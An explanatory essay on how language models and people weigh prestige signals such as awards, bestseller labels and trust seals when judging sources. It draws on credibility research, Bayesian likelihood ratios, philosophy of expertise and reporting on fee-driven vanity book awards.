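# How language models weigh awards, bestseller status and other prestige signals when judging sources

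## What prestige signals are and how models meet them

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer many questions by reading several sources and choosing which to follow. Suppose a user asks one of these chatbots whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds, and its search turns up two health books that disagree. The bookshop page for one has the label "award-winning bestseller", while the page for the other has only a title, an author's name and a summary. The excerpts are about equally well written, and neither cites a trial. The user will probably never learn how much weight, if any, the chatbot gave the label.

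"Award-winning bestseller" is a prestige signal, meaning a mark of standing attached to a source. Famous publishers, high-ranking journals and large followings are also prestige signals. The user needs the two books to be reliable. A source's reliability is how often its factual claims of a given kind are true. It can vary by subject, since a doctor who checks every sentence about vaccines may be careless about nutrition. Source credibility is how believable a person or model finds a source, whether or not it is reliable. A prestige signal can raise credibility by itself. Whether it should raise credibility depends on how much more often it appears on reliable sources than on unreliable ones.

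Books win prizes and readers for many reasons besides accuracy. A jury may reward a memoir about illness for its prose without checking the dosages in it. High sales show that a book is popular, but people may have bought it for its title. Influential books can also contain errors. Galen's writings shaped European medicine for well over a thousand years, although he had dissected animals and attributed many of their features to the human body.

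The word "award" also covers both selective prizes and vanity awards, and winners of either can print "award-winning" on the cover. A selective prize goes to few candidates, and its judges assess the work and gain nothing from who wins. A vanity award mainly reflects that the recipient paid fees or bought extras.

### Two routes into a model

Prestige can reach a model through its training or through the page it is reading. During training, a model processes a lot of writing about newspapers, journals, publishers and authors. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that models absorb the public image of these organisations along with the facts about them. The paper calls the result a latent source preference, an implicit leaning towards some sources that predictably affects which information a model selects.

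A name alone can change a model's judgement. When Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, changed only the masthead on screenshots of the same news articles, an image-reading model's credibility judgement changed substantially. Models can also recognise authors without being given their names. *What is Good?* (2026) examined 30 reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before its answer, from a task of sorting prose into tiers of quality. The model often identified the author from the passage itself, including Toni Morrison and George Orwell. Its only two mistakes on texts it recognised were to move prestigious journalism up to the literary tier. Deleting a byline may therefore not remove all the effects of prestige, at least for very famous writers.

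Prestige signals also reach a model through the text it is given when it answers, such as a line in the search results, an author's biography, a blurb or a badge beside a product. Much of this text arrives through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the web or a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer using both those passages and its training. Authors, publishers and sellers write many of these labels themselves, so they can influence this text much more directly than they can influence a model's training.

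Most real labels influence a model by both routes at once. "Winner of the Nobel Prize" on a cover can influence a model because its training text contained so much about that prize. An obscure award would have had little such coverage, so we can fairly safely infer that the model would have to rely on the general associations of the word "award". To study the routes separately, researchers invent sources or hide real ones. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made up newspapers, government agencies and social media users, so that no memory of a real outlet could interfere. In part of their work, Khan and colleagues replaced the names of sources with credentials such as follower counts.

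### What people do with a trusted name

The basic design of these experiments is much older than language models. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under names that most of the students either trusted or distrusted. They chose four disputed topics:

- whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription
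- whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine
- whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage
- whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955

Each topic had one article for and one against, with the same number of facts in each, and either article could appear under either of two names. An article on submarines was credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. An article on cinema was credited to *Fortune* magazine or to a syndicated movie-gossip columnist. Every student read a booklet of four articles, two under trusted names and two under distrusted ones.

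Five days before the reading, the students had filled in a questionnaire presented as a general opinion survey. It covered their views on the topics and their trust in a long list of sources. Of the students, 93.7% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% rated Pravda trustworthy. They answered again right after reading and once more four weeks later. The main analysis used 244 readings from the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

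Hovland and Weiss counted the readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position and subtracted those after which a student had moved away. The net shift was 23.0% for articles attributed to trusted sources and 6.6% for those attributed to distrusted ones. The attribution made no significant difference to what students learned: they answered 84.0% of the factual quiz questions correctly for articles from trusted sources and 81.5% for articles from distrusted ones. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had nearly disappeared, with net shifts of roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers learn the content regardless of its source, withhold agreement when they distrust the source, and gradually stop associating the content with it.

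The study is only an indirect guide to how awards affect belief. Contrary to the average result, the gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers about cinemas (16.7%) than *Fortune* did (12.9%). There was also no unsigned version of the articles, so we can't tell whether good names added belief or bad names reduced it. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the view that the bad names accounted for most of the effect. Testing an award sticker means comparing a label with no label, and Schuster and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for models by marking one of two conflicting records as having no source. Hovland and Weiss's articles also argued both sides of open questions, so nobody could say whether a student was right to be persuaded, and the experiment therefore measured credibility but not reliability.

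Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, treat credibility as a perception based mainly on whether people judge a source to be honest and unbiased, and whether they judge it to be competent. They divide credibility into four types by where the belief comes from. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople don't. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties have reported, and their first example is the Nobel Prize. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, and experienced credibility comes from dealing with the source over time. Fogg's later book *Persuasive Technology* illustrates reputed credibility on the web with a site that had won an award from *PC Magazine*.

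Schuster and colleagues used two of these categories in their tests on models. They represented presumed credibility by differences between types of source, such as a government agency and a private person, and reputed credibility by circulation and follower counts. The scheme also helps show what is wrong with a vanity award. An author who uses the label "award-winning" is claiming reputed credibility, which depends on a third party's independent judgement, but in a vanity award the author's payment largely replaces that judgement.

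Tseng and Fogg describe two errors people make in judging whether to trust computers, and both also apply to sources in general. A gullibility error is believing something that does not deserve belief, and an incredulity error is rejecting something that would have been useful. A chatbot that trusted every prestige label would often make gullibility errors. One that ignored all such labels would make an incredulity error whenever a label was informative, and that error is easier to overlook.

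*Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (Metzger, Flanagin and Medders, 2010) drew on focus groups with 109 participants and found that people routinely rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, to decide what to believe online. *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) described six of these shortcuts, of which the reputation and endorsement heuristics matter most here. Readers using the reputation heuristic find a source more credible if they recognise its name. Those using the endorsement heuristic believe a source because other people do, whether those people are friends or strangers who left star ratings.

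A bestseller label relies almost entirely on endorsement. An award from a known body also relies on reputation, because the reader has to recognise who gave it. Under another of the six, the persuasive intent heuristic, people distrust information that looks commercially motivated. Unexpected advertising on a website can trigger this distrust immediately. A bought award that looks like a jury's decision could benefit from endorsement without arousing that suspicion.

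Readers have good reasons to use these shortcuts. Checking the vitamin D claim properly means finding the trials, judging their methods and working out why they disagree, which takes longer than the few minutes most readers have. Metzger and Flanagin explain the shortcuts by bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time, information and mental effort, and so settle for an answer that is good enough for the purpose. Recognition is also some guide to reliability, because people tell one another about their past dealings with a source, and one with a long record of errors should in principle get a bad name. Metzger and Flanagin point to growing evidence that simple rules can work as well as laborious ones. People also combine shortcuts with other checks. In a survey of 3,991 American adults, respondents said that they double-checked facts and looked for support on other websites.

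This defence works only if the signal is hard to get without deserving it. Metzger and Flanagin cite research in which customer reviews predicted trust in an online shop better than the shop's reputation or assurance seals did. They note that a shop can control its reputation and seals more easily than its reviews. A chatbot that has two short excerpts and can't see the underlying trials is in much the same position as the hurried reader. But it can often run another search easily, so lack of time is a weaker excuse.

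### Which signals researchers have tried on models

Researchers have studied well-known names the most. Khan and colleagues tested news outlets, research journals and conferences, and shopping platforms, and Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested skincare brands. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied how a source's identity affects models searching for products, hotels or papers on a user's behalf. Studies have also tested marks of popularity and rank directly. Schuster and colleagues varied newspaper circulation, follower counts and academic titles. Khan and colleagues varied follower counts, the age of a news outlet and the h5-index, a measure of how heavily other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gave models scientific, legal and medical reasoning tasks along with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise.

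Nearly all experiments on sales language test what models choose, not what they believe. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added "best-selling" claims and expert recommendations to listings for headphones and coffee machines. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how much an "Overall Pick" badge on a shopping site influenced models' choices, and *Advertising to Agents* (2026) did something similar with praise in the descriptions of software tools that a model can call. Chu and Hou cite a 2025 study by Filandrianos and colleagues in which authority and social-proof language (claims that experts or many customers approve) shifted recommendations for several kinds of product, including books.

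The evidence is thinnest for awards. The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* lists them among the credentials studied but gives no separate result for them. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment in which two books make conflicting factual claims and only the award differs, or one that compares a bought award with a selective prize. There also seems to be no controlled test of whether a bestseller label makes models more likely to believe what a book says. Results from shopping may not carry over, because people who buy headphones have at least listened to them, while most people who buy a health book have not tested its advice.

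## When prestige is evidence of reliability

A reader who trusts a health book more because it won an award is usually relying on four assumptions:

1. The judges can tell reliable books from unreliable ones.
2. The judges prefer reliable books when they choose a winner.
3. The label on the cover accurately reports their choice.
4. The reader has no better evidence about the book.

If all four are true, the reader has a good reason to trust the winner more than an unknown rival. But any of them can be false, even when the award is famous and honestly given.

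Judges often lack the ability to tell whether a source is reliable. A jury of novelists probably can't tell whether a dose of vitamin D is safe. A jury of doctors would do better, but even they may struggle with claims about diet, many of which concern diseases that take decades to develop. The same problem affects professional credentials, since the people who grant them have to know the subject. The philosopher Alvin Goldman raises this worry in *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between experts. He cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, which he thinks puts its practitioners' expertise in serious doubt despite their many credentials.

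Judges can also be excellent at their job but select for something other than reliability. Suppose a novelist wins a major fiction prize and then writes a book about treating her arthritis through diet, which her publisher advertises as the work of a "prize-winning author". The fiction jury had no reason to consider her views on arthritis. Readers who trust her diet because of the prize show the halo effect, in which a good opinion of one quality spreads to others without separate evidence for them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly for one quality tended to rate him highly for the rest.

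Readers can also give a science prize too much weight outside the field it was awarded for. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, and the committee had good evidence about his chemistry. In a 1970 book he recommended large doses of vitamin C against colds, a subject on which the committee had no evidence about his advice. Later trials found that, in the general population, people who took vitamin C every day caught about as many colds as people who didn't.

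The label "award-winning" may also misrepresent what the judges chose, because it doesn't specify which award the book won or what for. The prize may have been for the cover design or for an earlier book by the same author, and a vanity award may have involved hardly any selection. The assumption that the reader has no better evidence is especially doubtful for a chatbot, which can often search for the underlying trials.

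These assumptions describe only one way for a label to be informative. A prize whose judges never check facts could still go mostly to reliable books, for example if the publishers that submit books employ fact-checkers. How informative a label is depends on how often it appears on reliable books compared with how often it appears on unreliable ones.

### How far a label should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, because the thing is true four times for every time it is false. The rule is then:

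odds after seeing the label = odds before × [P(label | reliable) ÷ P(label | unreliable)]

P(label | reliable) is the share of reliable books that have the label, and P(label | unreliable) is the share of unreliable books that have it. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the label is among reliable books as among unreliable ones.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 2,000 health books, of which 1,000 are reliable and 1,000 are not. Before looking at any label, a reader should give each book a 50% chance of being reliable.

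| What the reader sees | Reliable books | Unreliable books | Likelihood ratio | Chance the book is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prize | 20 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Vanity award, equally common in both groups | 40 | 40 | 1 | 50% |
| Vanity award, commoner on unreliable books | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 40% |
| No selective prize | 980 | 995 | 0.98 | 49.6% |

The selective prize goes to 2% of the reliable books and 0.5% of the unreliable ones. Of its 25 winners, 20 are reliable, so the prize should raise the reader's confidence in a book from 50% to 80%. A vanity award that 4% of each group buys should leave that confidence at 50%. If 4% of reliable authors and 6% of unreliable ones buy the award, perhaps because authors with weak evidence need it more, the reader should trust a book that has it slightly less.

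Lacking the selective prize is almost no evidence that a book is unreliable, because 98% of reliable books lack it too. A chatbot comparing a prizewinner with an unlabelled book should therefore raise its estimate of the winner's reliability and leave its estimate of the other's almost unchanged. The absence of a signal is such weak evidence only when the signal is rare. If 95% of reliable medical authors and 40% of unreliable ones held a medical licence, learning that an author had none would lower a reader's confidence that the author was reliable from 50% to about 8%.

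The share of similar books that are reliable matters as much as the ratio. Among diet books that promise to cure cancer, perhaps only one in ten is reliable. The same selective prize, with its ratio of 4, would then raise the reader's confidence from 10% to only 31%.

Readers usually also want to know whether a particular claim is true, and a label affects that estimate less than it affects the estimate of the book's reliability. Suppose 90% of the claims in reliable books are true, compared with 50% in unreliable ones. Before the reader sees a prize, a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and the selective prize raises this to 82%. Now suppose a prizewinner and a book without the prize disagree about whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds. If both answers were equally likely at the start, and the two books make their mistakes independently, the prizewinner has about a 66% chance of being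 right. A prize four times as common on reliable books as on unreliable ones would therefore justify odds of only about two to one on the disputed claim.

### A seal that marked worse websites

The economist Benjamin Edelman seems to have found a ratio below 1 in practice. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), he studied the seals that websites display to show that visitors can trust them. He used Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones, which is the condition the example above relies on. He then tested whether trustworthy sites did get the seals more often.

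The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman assessed sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's programs gave a different email address to each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the software that sites offered and scanned it for spyware. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, Edelman found that 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

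Because very few of the sites had the seal, these figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Nearly 95% of the certified sites still passed the tests, since most popular sites were already safe. Avoiding every certified site would have been an overreaction, though visitors were wrong to take the seal as reassurance.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The two sides also measured somewhat different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned the use of personal information, and Edelman acknowledges that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify.

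The rejection rate and the bad result can both be true, because the quality of the certified sites depends on who applies as well as on who passes. Suppose 2.5% of all sites are untrustworthy, these sites are three times as likely to apply as the others, and the certifier rejects 30% of untrustworthy applicants and 10% of trustworthy ones. With these numbers, which I chose to fit, the certifier rejects about 11% of applicants, and about 5.6% of certified sites are untrustworthy, more than twice the share among all sites. The label should therefore lower trust in a site, even though the certifier rejects untrustworthy applicants at a higher rate. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection, in which those with the most to hide have the most reason to seek the label.

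Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and slight positive value. Readers therefore can't tell from a label's name and appearance whether its ratio is above or below 1, and somebody has to check who receives it.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if some users are naive or learn slowly. A certifier that starts with good members earns a good reputation, and later members with worse practices can benefit from it until users notice. The same could happen to a book prize that lowers its standards. A language model that learned about the prize mainly from older writing might be slow to learn of the change.

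### What else a layperson can go on

Likelihood ratios are useful only to a reader who has some idea of what they are, and most readers have never counted the reliable and unreliable winners of anything. Goldman's paper starts from that position. A novice hears two apparent experts disagree and has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to settle it. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

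- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A selective prize for accuracy would be an appraisal by meta-experts. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that its members consider fundamental. An award from nutrition researchers therefore mainly shows that they find the author's views acceptable, which is valuable if the researchers are right about nutrition.

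Novices find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field can't tell whether they are true. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this can be a sign of greater expertise, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

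Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with pharmaceutical sponsors. He doesn't assume that researchers with an interest are lying, since interests can also distort sincere opinions. The same check applies to organisations that give awards. If an organisation earns more money by naming more winners, its praise deserves less weight, even if its judges are sincere.

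Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Novices who can't answer the experts' questions themselves can still check some of their past answers, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later become easy for anyone to check. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who can't repair an engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

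Track records also give people a reason to trust credentials. If some experts have repeatedly been shown to be right, novices can reasonably infer that the people those experts train and recommend are likely to be good too. A prize can be evidence of reliability in the same way, provided that a chain of recommendations leads back to people whose success somebody could check. This is much harder to establish for long-term dietary advice than for engine repair.

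Neil Levy, another philosopher, accepts these criteria but doubts that they help the readers who need them most. In *No Trespassing!* (2024), he argues that people use them to extend the trust they already have to new sources. For example, a professorship will impress people who trust universities but look like a sign of corruption to people who think universities are corrupt. He also thinks that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. On his account, readers would need expertise in the field to apply the criteria deeply enough to settle a dispute from scratch.

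This objection seems strongest for a reader who has no idea whom to trust. A model is rarely in that position, because training has given it many beliefs about institutions and much knowledge of the subject matter. But Levy's argument implies that prestige signals will help the model only to the extent that its initial trust in institutions is sound.

### Many endorsements from one opinion

Counting the experts who agree can mislead a novice, even though agreement looks like the simplest of Goldman's criteria to apply. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a thousand followers agree with him, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed even if he had been wrong.

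The mathematics is the same likelihood ratio, applied to two people. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The combined strength of their testimony is:

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

The first bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone. The second is what Y's opinion adds for a reader who already knows X's. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 100%, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The bracket also equals 1 if Y adopts X's opinions 40% of the time, whether they are true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

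Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y can meet this condition by reaching the conclusion separately, such as through an independent experiment, or by listening to X's reasons, looking for objections that X missed, and agreeing only after answering them. Y therefore doesn't have to be completely independent of X. Goldman uses creationism as a test case. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with them, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

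Sales figures are a poor count of independent opinions. Many people buy a book because it is already on a bestseller list or because a friend bought it. Their purchases add no further evidence that the book is accurate, unless people are more likely to follow the crowd when a book is accurate.

Nutrition books show that high sales can be poor evidence of reliability. *Dangerous nutritional advice in 100 best selling books* (Ernst, 2020) describes an analysis of the summaries of 100 bestselling nutrition books. Thirty-one of the books promised to cure or prevent diseases such as diabetes, heart disease, cancer and dementia. Advice on which foods to eat or avoid varied widely and was often contradictory. When two bestsellers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and their bestseller status doesn't help the reader decide which.

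Different prestige labels can also share a cause. Suppose a health book has won a prize and become a bestseller. If the two labels were independent given the book's reliability, we could multiply their likelihood ratios. With invented ratios of 4 for the prize and 2 for the bestseller label, the combined ratio would be 8, which would raise a reader's confidence that the book is reliable from 50% to 89%. But prizes increase sales. If the prize's publicity increased sales equally for reliable and unreliable winners, and these winners would not have become bestsellers without it, the bestseller label would add no evidence, and the reader's confidence should stay at 80%, the level justified by the prize alone.

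A publicity campaign can also make prestige signals depend on one another, even when none of the prizes means much. A publisher with a large budget might pay the entry fees for several awards, buy advertising that increases sales, and promote the author's social media account. The reader then sees three or four labels that all show that somebody spent money on the book. A model that treated each label as independent evidence could become very confident in the book because of one marketing budget.

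It is hard to tell how far labels depend on one another, especially in science. Levy points out that scientists rely constantly on one another's data, methods and judgement, so some dependence is necessary and healthy. Deciding how much is too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. Citation counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Levy considers them a good rough guide to how highly other researchers think of a paper or its author, but they could also reflect a group that cites its friends and ignores its critics. A reader who can't tell how dependent the labels are should at least avoid multiplying the ratios as if the labels were independent.

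### When the reader can see the evidence

Direct evidence about a claim makes a signal about its source redundant, which is called screening off. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has good reason to check the forecast, but once she looks out of the window and sees rain, even an excellent forecast adds nothing to her knowledge of whether it is raining now.

Prestige is usually several steps away from the facts. If vitamin D tablets prevent colds, trials should tend to show it. The trial results should then influence what researchers believe, and the researchers' beliefs should influence which books they honour. The prize is informative because it allows the reader to infer something about the trials that she hasn't seen. Once she has read the trials, she no longer needs the inference. In the notation of probability:

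P(claim | evidence, label) = P(claim | evidence)

A reader who knows that nutrition researchers gave the book a prize can still learn a great deal from the trials, but the prize adds little once the reader has understood them. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, finds that many views in philosophy rely on the reverse principle, that a rational person's judgement screens off the evidence it came from, and argues that this principle is false.

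Screening off is complete only if the reader sees all the relevant evidence and can assess it properly. A book may describe one favourable trial in detail and leave out three unfavourable ones. A jury of specialists would probably know about those three, so its decision would carry information that the book's argument lacks. Specialists may also notice weaknesses in a trial that a newcomer would miss. So a good authority's judgment usually still deserves a little weight after the reader has heard the argument, though strong evidence can easily outweigh it.

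Many readers are much further from the ideal than that. The Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes its author's youthful reading of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*. The author found Velikovsky obviously correct, then the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other unorthodox historians were nearly as persuasive, although their theories contradicted one another. The author concluded that his own sense of a convincing argument was useless in this field, and chose to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

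This is also an argument from likelihood ratios. If a reader finds false theories of ancient history convincing as often as true ones, then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that reader. It isn't evidence either way, so the professors' standing still counts and is the best evidence available. The author still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people should be much warier than that, and that "taking ideas seriously" is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He also admits that only people who never give up on arguments can discover that something basic in the accepted view is wrong.

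The weight a chatbot should give to prestige depends on what other evidence it has. If it has only two short excerpts and no trial reports, a selective prize may be the most informative evidence available. If it can open the trial reports, it can often assess them more competently than the person who asked the question, and the prize should count for very little. Good writing in a passage that cites nothing is weaker evidence than a selective prize, because it is easy to write fluently in support of a false claim.

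### Counterfeit signs of expertise

Laypeople have to judge expertise by indirect signs, such as qualifications, publications and the approval of professional bodies. Most people know what these signs are, including those who want to deceive others. The more people rely on a sign, the more worthwhile it becomes to fake it. In *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment*, Levy (2018) calls the result epistemic pollution.

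Levy's examples come mainly from health. Pharmaceutical companies worked with Elsevier, a leading scientific publisher, to promote their products in publications that imitated peer-reviewed journals. Predatory journals will publish almost anything for a fee. A small group of doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians to promote socially conservative views on child health, and many people mistook its statements for those of the whole profession. The profession's main body is the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics.

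Genuine institutions can also make prestige signals less reliable. Levy mentions a Malaysian university that encouraged its staff to cite one another to improve its ratings. Even academics have disagreed about whether certain fee-charging journals are legitimate. Levy concludes that we can't reasonably expect ordinary people to make such distinctions.

The invented figures from earlier show how vanity awards can weaken the label "award-winning". Suppose a reader sees only that label and can't tell which award the book won. The selective prize went to 20 reliable books and 5 unreliable ones, and the worse of the two vanity awards went to 40 reliable books and 60 unreliable ones. If no book won both, the label appears on 60 reliable books and 65 unreliable ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.92, so the reader's confidence that the book is reliable should fall from 50% to 48%. The selective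 prize is still as informative as before, but its winners get no benefit from a label they share with so many other books.

Levy similarly argues that when people discover that some journals are shams, they have reason to trust even honest journals less. He mainly proposes regulating the institutions that produce and certify information, because he thinks individual readers can't solve the problem by being more careful.

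Other philosophers doubt that readers can leave it to institutions to judge sources. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, respond to Levy's later book *Bad Beliefs*. They find his emphasis on improving the information around us initially attractive, but argue that uncritical deference to authority is still irrational. Relying on signs of good character instead of credentials doesn't seem to avoid the problem either. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, argues that advising laypeople to look for displays of intellectual virtue is likely to fail, because people without expertise often put on such displays too.

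For awards, at least, most of the useful information is in the name of the award and how it chooses its winners, so a reader who checks these can sometimes judge a book's reliability better without knowing anything about nutrition. In the invented example, a book described only as "award-winning" has a 48% chance of being reliable. That rises to 80% if the award was the selective prize and falls to 40% if it was the vanity award.

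## How vanity awards, bestseller labels and book marketing are made

Jane Friedman, who advises authors on publishing, writes in her introduction to an article by the journalist Mary Garden that most book awards charge the authors who enter them. She adds that some of these awards are useful, but most make no difference to an author's sales or career. Knowing how an award business makes its money helps to identify the useful ones.

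### A company with fifteen book festivals

JM Northern Media, an American company, ran the Paris Book Festival, the New York Book Festival, the Halloween Book Festival and a dozen others. In *Awards Profiteering*, a 2013 investigation with later updates, the author watchdog Writer Beware followed an entry from the first email to the prize. The novelist Victoria Strauss writes most of Writer Beware's articles.

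JM Northern recruited entrants by bulk email. Once it had an author's address, it kept sending invitations to its festivals. An entry cost $50, or $75 for the Hollywood Book Festival, and authors who entered more than one festival got 10% off. Each festival had at least 15 categories.

The Hollywood festival received 2,740 entries in 2012, according to a news article that Writer Beware cites. At $75 each, those entries would have brought in $205,500. Writer Beware assumed that each of the company's other 14 festivals had 1,500 entries, and estimated total fee income at more than $1.25 million a year. This is a rough guess because only the Hollywood count has a source. The fees have since risen to $90 to $100, according to Writer Beware's guide *Contests and Awards*, last updated in December 2025.

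JM Northern promised that "a panel of industry experts" would judge the books, but it didn't name the experts. Writer Beware suspects that the staff of such awards often choose the winners themselves, perhaps at random, though it has no direct evidence of how JM Northern's judges worked.

Authors could also spend money after entering. The entry form had a question about buying promotional items or a critique, and a publicity firm under the same ownership sold critiques for $150 or $350. Winners could pay $75 per title to appear on the company's book marketing site. One author with an honourable mention found that attending the awards dinner would cost $115.

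Winners in the ordinary categories seem to have received only a framed certificate. The grand prize at each festival was between $500 and $1,500, plus a plane ticket to the ceremony. Three grand-prize winners told Writer Beware they had received their cheques. The one who went to the ceremony said it consisted of drinks, snacks, a speech and a display of the winning books, rather than a usual festival with speakers and exhibitors.

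Some later winners had trouble getting paid. The winner of the 2018 San Francisco Book Festival wrote that her $1,500 arrived only after the California Attorney General's office contacted JM Northern. The Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses, gave the company an F for failing to respond to complaints.

For most winners, then, the main benefit was the right to use the words "award-winning". The award's name added little, since two of the grand-prize winners said their publishers had never heard of the festivals.

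### How many entrants win

The share of entrants who win is more informative than the fee. In 2025 Garden paid $99 to enter her memoir for an Australian award she had seen advertised on Instagram and Facebook. She calls it the "Big Shot Quill Award" to avoid singling out the real one. Authors entered 129 books in 17 categories. The judges named 97 of the books (75%) as finalists and gave gold, silver or bronze to 45 (35%). In one category, the winner was the only entry.

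Garden, one of 12 finalists for memoir, flew to Melbourne and paid $275 for the gala dinner, but won nothing. The organisers didn't tell the winners in advance, so finalists who wanted to collect a trophy in person had to buy a ticket without knowing whether they had won.

These prices give the organisers a reason to name many finalists. If the organisers charged one fee per book, the entries brought in about $12,800. Fifty dinner tickets would bring in another $13,750, and an author is much more likely to buy one after becoming a finalist. The Alliance of Independent Authors is a membership organisation for self-published authors. Its investigator, John Doppler, argues in *How Indie Authors Can Avoid Predatory Awards* that organisers who sell stickers and trophies to winners also benefit from having as many winners as possible. He mentions one organiser that hands out more than 820 awards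 a year.

The judging also looked weak. Some weeks after the dinner, the organisers invited Garden to apply to be an unpaid judge the following year. The Australian Society of Authors recommends paying judges $2,250 to $3,250 for 50 to 99 books. Some of the 2025 judges were business people, and one had entered her own book, although it didn't win.

Garden observed that newspapers repeated the award organisers' claims. One reported that a local author was in the running for a "prestigious national book award". A chatbot that searched for the author's name could find that article and treat it as independent confirmation, even though the reporter may have relied only on the award's own publicity.

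Authors can also improve their chances by entering several awards. If five awards each honour 35% of entries and the results are independent, an author who enters all five has about an 88% chance of winning at least one. The five entries would cost $495 at Garden's price. The cover will show only the awards the author won. Writer Beware's *Awards Profiteers* (2015) notes that some books display several such awards, which can represent hundreds of dollars in fees.

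Larger awards may honour a smaller share of entrants and still produce hundreds of labels. Entering the American Legacy Book Awards costs $77 per title per category. Their organiser, American Book Fest (2025), announced more than 400 winners and finalists in over 100 categories and said it had received thousands of entries. If there were 2,000 entries, about a fifth received an honour.

Organisers then sell seals and certificates to the winners. The Moonbeam Children's Book Awards once offered them 35 items, from a $5 certificate folder to a $1,423 marketing package, though the organiser had removed some of the most expensive by October 2025. Writer Beware's files include an award that nearly every entrant wins, but whose winners have to buy the trophy. Professional bodies sell seals too. The Alliance of Independent Authors reports that winners of the International Association of Culinary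 Professionals' cookbook awards must pay to display the seal, from $500 for a digital version to $1,000 for 10,000 stickers.

### Selective prizes charge fees too

Several readers commenting on Writer Beware's articles defended these awards by arguing that somebody has to pay for running them. One pointed out that the National Book Awards, among the most prestigious in the United States, also charge for entry. Writer Beware agrees that a fee alone proves little, since many legitimate awards use fees to pay for administration, readers or the prize itself.

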